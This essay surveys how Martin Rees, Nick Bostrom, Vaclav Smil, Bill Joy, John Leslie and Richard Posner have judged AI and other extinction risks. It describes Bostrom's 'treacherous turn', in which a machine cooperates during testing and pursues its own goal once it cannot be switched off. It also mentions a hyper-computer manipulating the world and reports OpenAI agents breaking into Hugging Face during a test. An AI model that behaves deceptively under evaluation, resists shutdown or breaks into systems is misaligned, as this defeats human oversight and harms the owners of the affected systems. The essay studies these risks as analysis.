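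Rees explained this more fully in a Harvard lecture, published as *The world in 2050 and beyond* (Rees 2014). He wanted experts to assess "which alleged risks are pure science fiction, and which could conceivably become real". A decade earlier he had called superintelligent machines "probably science fiction". Now he said that nobody knew where the boundary lay, and that experts disagreed. Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, thought the field already needed guidelines, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the fears misguided. The following year Rees called scientists "rotten forecasters", often worse than science fiction writers.

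The lecture also partly filled a gap in Rees's earlier writing, since his 2008 foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's collection had not mentioned anything that an ultraintelligent machine might do to people. In 2014 he imagined a "hyper-computer" that developed a mind of its own, got into the internet and the devices connected to it, and manipulated the rest of the world. Its goals might be "utterly orthogonal to human wishes". Bostrom had been using the word "orthogonality" for the idea that a machine of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal, so Rees may have taken this from him. The scenario is still only a sketch, because Rees doesn't explain how manipulation would lead to a catastrophe.

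Progress in AI had less effect on Rees's estimate of when human-level AI might arrive. In *Robots in 2050 and Beyond*, a speech from about 2017, he was impressed that DeepMind's computer had beaten the world champion at Go. He said that expert players had programmed the chess computer Deep Blue in detail, whereas the Go machine had learned from huge numbers of games, and its designers didn't know how it reached its decisions. But he still thought that human-level AI might take decades or centuries. In his 2015 essay on machines that think, he had written that cautious people expected it to take centuries.

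### Why Rees still ranks biology first

In the 2014 lecture, Rees's "worst nightmare" was a fanatical environmentalist who had the skill to make a virus and believed there were too many people. The deadliest virus would spread easily and take a long time to cause symptoms. He discussed thinking machines separately, among the trends beyond 2050. In The Observer's *Martin Rees Q&A*, he named the misuse of biotechnology and computer technology as the most worrying danger over the next ten or twenty years.

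In 2018, Martin Rees published *On the Future*, a broad survey of humanity's prospects. A reviewer quoted in Quanta Magazine (2018) called it a guidebook for the responsible use of science. Since then, Rees has talked more about people's dependence on networks. In a New Statesman (2022) profile, he asked readers to imagine that the internet had failed during the pandemic. According to the podcast Keen On America, he thought that society could collapse within "two or three days" of such a failure, and was "very skeptical" that AI would take over. The podcast contrasted him with Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer and recent Nobel laureate, who took the danger much more seriously.

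Rees made the same comparison in a House of Lords speech in June 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Rees of Ludlow debates involving the Department for Business and Trade* (2026). He thought experts such as Hinton might be exaggerating when they spoke of human extinction. He was less concerned about "the science fiction scenarios of a takeover by superintelligence" than about the breakdown or sabotage of electricity grids, satellite navigation and the internet. Two months later, Feder reported that Rees's worst fears were an engineered pandemic and a breakdown of global networks. Feder adds that such threats are growing as AI and biotechnology advance, so AI can worsen Rees's other fears without being his main one.

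He puts biology first mostly because it is hard to police. Building a nuclear weapon takes large facilities that inspectors can detect, but one person in a laboratory can make a pathogen. This is a good reason to worry about pathogens, but it doesn't show that a machine takeover is unlikely. By the same standard, the most advanced AI should be easier to regulate than biology, since training it requires enormous data centres. That advantage shrinks once people can copy the finished program and run it elsewhere.

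In the same speech, he told the Lords that something unfamiliar is not necessarily improbable, a maxim he had also used in 2014. He was defending his concern about network failures and rogue viruses, but the maxim is equally a reason not to dismiss superintelligence easily. His distinction between takeover and sabotage is also less sharp than it sounds, because machines can commit sabotage themselves. A month after he spoke, OpenAI's agents committed a kind of sabotage when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

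Some evidence suggests that Rees ranks AI higher. CSER, the Cambridge centre, describes a podcast whose host asked him why he considered AI one of the foremost existential risks. That wording is the host's, but it may be compatible with what Rees says elsewhere. In 2014 he said that most of the disasters he feared would not kill everyone and so were not strictly existential. He also discussed the philosopher Derek Parfit's question of whether killing all of humanity would be only slightly worse than killing 90 per cent of it. Some people think it would be incomparably worse, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. Someone who agrees could rank viruses first among the century's likely disasters and still put AI near the top of the extinction risks.

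The remoteness of human-level machines was probably not Rees's main reason for putting biology first, since he had accepted by 2017 that they might be only decades away and his ranking stayed the same. More likely, he finds misused biology and failing networks easier to picture and more urgent. He may also regard the replacement of people by machines as less of a disaster than Leslie did. In 2015 he described humanity as a "transient and primitive precursor" of a machine culture that would spread far beyond the Earth, and he saw no more reason to think such machines were zombies than to think other people were. Leslie had feared that they might have no conscious life.

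### Bostrom's book on superintelligence

Bostrom wrote 89 words on badly programmed superintelligence in 2002 and a whole book, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. His example of a machine that builds a giant calculator hardly changed, except that in the book the machine builds it to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. The book mainly added the argument around the example.

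In the book, Bostrom first argued for orthogonality and for something like Omohundro's drives towards self-protection and resources. He then considered whether one project could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it, which he thought more likely if machines improved very quickly. He also argued that good behaviour during testing would be poor evidence of safety. A weak machine might cooperate because people could still switch it off, then pursue its own goal once they no longer could, which Bostrom called a "treacherous turn".

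Bostrom's later work explained much of what his 2002 entry had assumed, including how people might try to stop the machine and fail. The least convincing step was still the move from computers into the physical world. In his most detailed scenario, the machine hides its plans and then attacks with weapons made in tiny factories, so he was still relying on advanced nanotechnology.

Progress in neural networks can't explain most of this change. *The Superintelligent Will* set out Bostrom's two claims about goals in the spring of 2012, some months before a neural network won an image-recognition contest and convinced many researchers that the method worked. He also doesn't seem to have thought AI negligible earlier, since he ranked it fourth in 2002. His book *Superintelligence* is consistent with the explanation that his first entry was short partly because he had little analysis to draw on,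 but it does not show that the analysis is correct.

Bostrom did address two of the other reasons in the book. He discussed the AI winters and the field's missed dates, and remarked that forecasters like to place radical change about twenty years away, close enough to attract attention but too far off to damage their reputations soon. He also reported expert surveys whose combined median estimate gave human-level machines a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. He still had no reliable date, but he now explained whether one was needed.

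His later work also covers subjects other than machines. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he asked what would happen if some invention made mass destruction cheap and easy, a worry much like Rees's about biology. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he asked what people would find worth doing if superintelligence went well and solved their practical problems. He was already interested in its benefits in 2002, when he argued that a superintelligence could protect people from other dangers.

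### Smil's scepticism about AI

Smil seems to have changed his assessment the least. In an extract from his book *Invention and Innovation*, Smil (2023) recalls predictions that AI would have taken over medical diagnosis by now. Instead, IBM announced in January 2022 that it was selling Watson, its best-known AI system, and leaving health care. A review by Entrepreneurial Leaders quotes his conclusion that progress towards AI "must be measured across decades and generations".

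Smil was blunter in *Innovation with grains of salt*, a 2024 essay for the Swiss bank Pictet. He ridiculed Kurzweil's forecast that, between 2029 and 2035, diligent people's risk of dying would stop rising with age. He called most media claims about AI "supernaïve hype" and did not expect language models to transform society, crime or politics. He suggested that readers list the changes that matter most and ask what AI would do for each within five or ten years. His own list included the elimination of nuclear weapons, economic development in Africa and an end to malnutrition.

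Most of these remarks concern AI's benefits rather than its dangers. But if he is right that AI can't transform society, it presumably can't destroy it either. He cites the field's failed promises and, to a lesser extent, how far off the technology is. His method in 2005 and 2008 suggested a different reason, the lack of any precedent. Perhaps the field's record mattered more to him than his catastrophe writing shows, or he came to rely on it only later, as the claims grew more insistent.

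Watson is weak support for him because it was one company's product, and today's language models work differently. It is also unclear how many of the "decades and generations" are left, since AI research had already been going for nearly seventy years. His better argument is that the physical world changes slowly. Steel, cement, fertiliser and electricity come from much the same processes as fifty years ago, with gradual gains in efficiency, and computing is the great exception. A machine could therefore become very clever long before anyone had rebuilt the factories and power stations it would need to control. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between intelligence and power, but it is less reassuring about attacks on existing equipment.

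In a webinar after the book came out, Smil applied the same sense of scale to AI's electricity supply. According to Fundación Bankinter's *The Energy Reality Behind AI’s Big Promises*, common forecasts have the United States adding about 50 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, as much as fifty cities of a million people use. Smil thought some of this demand was real and a significant part was hype. He also ranked health care, including diagnosis, first among the uses of AI that deserved scarce electricity. He had mocked the claim that AI would replace radiologists, but he evidently thought it could help them.

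### Joy, Leslie and Posner

Joy's worries had begun to shift by 2003. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, a Wired interview from that year, he said his biggest worry in 2000 had been that people weren't paying attention, and that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had obviously changed that. He also talked about computer viruses that might erase people's disks, a nearer danger than intelligent robots.

CSGE's *50 Years of Advancements*, an announcement from a group of computer science entrepreneurs at Berkeley, describes a much later talk by Joy. He promised to discuss managing technology and climate change and, above all, the future of AI and scientific computing. The announcement doesn't mention extinction, but it says he invests in an AI company and advises it without pay. In 2000 he had wanted to limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge, but he evidently doesn't think this rules out every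 kind of AI. He could still fear AI that copies or improves itself.

Leslie returned to the subject of extinction just before the advances in neural networks. In *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (2010), he named germ warfare, environmental collapse and "many another factor" as possible causes. His main argument was again the doomsday argument. If people spread across the galaxy, perhaps only one human in 100,000 would have lived as early as you, but if they died out soon, about one in ten would have been your contemporary.

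Those figures make your position 10,000 times as likely if extinction is near. Someone who first put the chance of early extinction at 5 per cent, and treated galactic expansion as the only alternative, would have to raise that estimate to about 99.8 per cent. Leslie admitted that people disagree about how to apply such reasoning, and he concluded only that the chances of colonising the galaxy cannot be high. The argument is the same whatever the cause of extinction, so it gave him no reason to move computers up or down his list. His choice of two other examples is very weak evidence that he had stopped worrying about computers.

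If Parson is right that Posner set intelligent machines aside because they needed decades of scientific advance, then AI should deserve a more detailed analysis today, since two of those decades have passed. Only a later statement from Posner could show whether he agreed, because his 2004 book is not evidence of what he thought after 2010.
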